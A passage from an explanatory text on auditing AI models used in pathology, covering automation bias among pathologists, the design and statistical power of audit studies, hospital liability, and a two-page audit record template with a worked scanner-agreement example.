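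Rosbach and colleagues (2024) tested 28 trained pathology experts in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*. The participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in images, first alone and then with AI advice. The advice improved their estimates overall, but in 7 per cent of cases they abandoned a correct assessment for the AI's wrong one. The advice came without explanations, so the experiment doesn't show whether naming features would change how often this happens.

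Named features may work better than heatmaps because they show which pattern the model responded to. Zafeiriou and colleagues propose a study in which pathologists grade biopsies with access to the morphology maps and the removal test, but they haven't run it yet. The study should include cases that the system grades wrongly. If nearly all the system's grades are right, a tool that only persuades pathologists to agree with the system will appear to improve their accuracy.

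An audit team also has advantages that the clinicians in these experiments lacked, such as control panels and hundreds of slides. To test whether access to internal features helps such a team, researchers could train a set of models, plant known shortcuts in some of them, and give the models to teams with and without that access. They would then compare how many faults each approach finds, how many false alarms it raises and how many hours it takes. The study would have to be fairly large. If one approach found 8 of 10 planted faults and the other found 5 of 10, a difference that big would arise by chance about a third of the time even if the approaches were equally good. To reliably detect a true difference between 80 and 50 per cent, researchers would need to test each approach on about 39 faulty models.

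### A minimum audit record

A hospital may also hesitate to look for faults because finding one could expose it to blame. Wang and Odabachian note that the pathologist, the hospital or the developer may be responsible for a wrong diagnosis, and that the division of responsibility is unsettled. A written finding that a model fails on one scanner would be awkward for a hospital that kept using the model with that scanner. The best protection is to agree before testing which results will lead to restricted use, suspension or a report to the vendor.

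The record can fit on two pages. The example below uses the Gleason system's published results, but the claim threshold, decision and repeat date are invented.

| Entry | What to write down | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | One statement that a test could prove wrong, with the threshold for failure | Grade Groups from different scanners agree at κ 0.80 or above |
| Model version | Encoder, layer, task model, dictionary and decision thresholds, with a checksum for each file | UNI2-h, block 18; dictionary of 2,048 features; five grading networks |
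| Slides | Source, number of patients, scanners, stain, and every exclusion with its reason | 339 biopsies from 185 patients, three scanners; 16 biopsies excluded |
| Readers | Number, experience, what they could see, and any link to the developer | Up to three pathologists, grading on screen |
| Tests | Procedure, controls and results, including the unfavourable ones | Against Leica: Grundium κ 0.87, Hamamatsu κ 0.74 |
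| Failures | Wrong results, unscorable slides and anything left unexplained | Claim fails for Hamamatsu; 16 Hamamatsu scans not scorable |
| Decision | What the hospital will do, who decided, and who has been told | No use on Hamamatsu scans; vendor informed |
| Repeat date | A fixed date and the changes that would bring it forward | 12 months, or any new encoder, scanner or stain |

The biopsies left out of the comparison deserve as much attention as the scores. Zafeiriou and colleagues compared the three scanners on 323 of the 339 biopsies, because in the other 16 the software had cut the Hamamatsu scan into fragments too small to grade. The agreement figures therefore leave out nearly 5 per cent of the biopsies. In a hospital, the patients concerned would have had slides returned without a grade.

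The laboratory should keep the list of slides and patches, the readers' original answers and the random seeds with the record so that another pathologist can rerun the tests. It can also add each later override of the model, so that the next auditor has difficult cases to start from.
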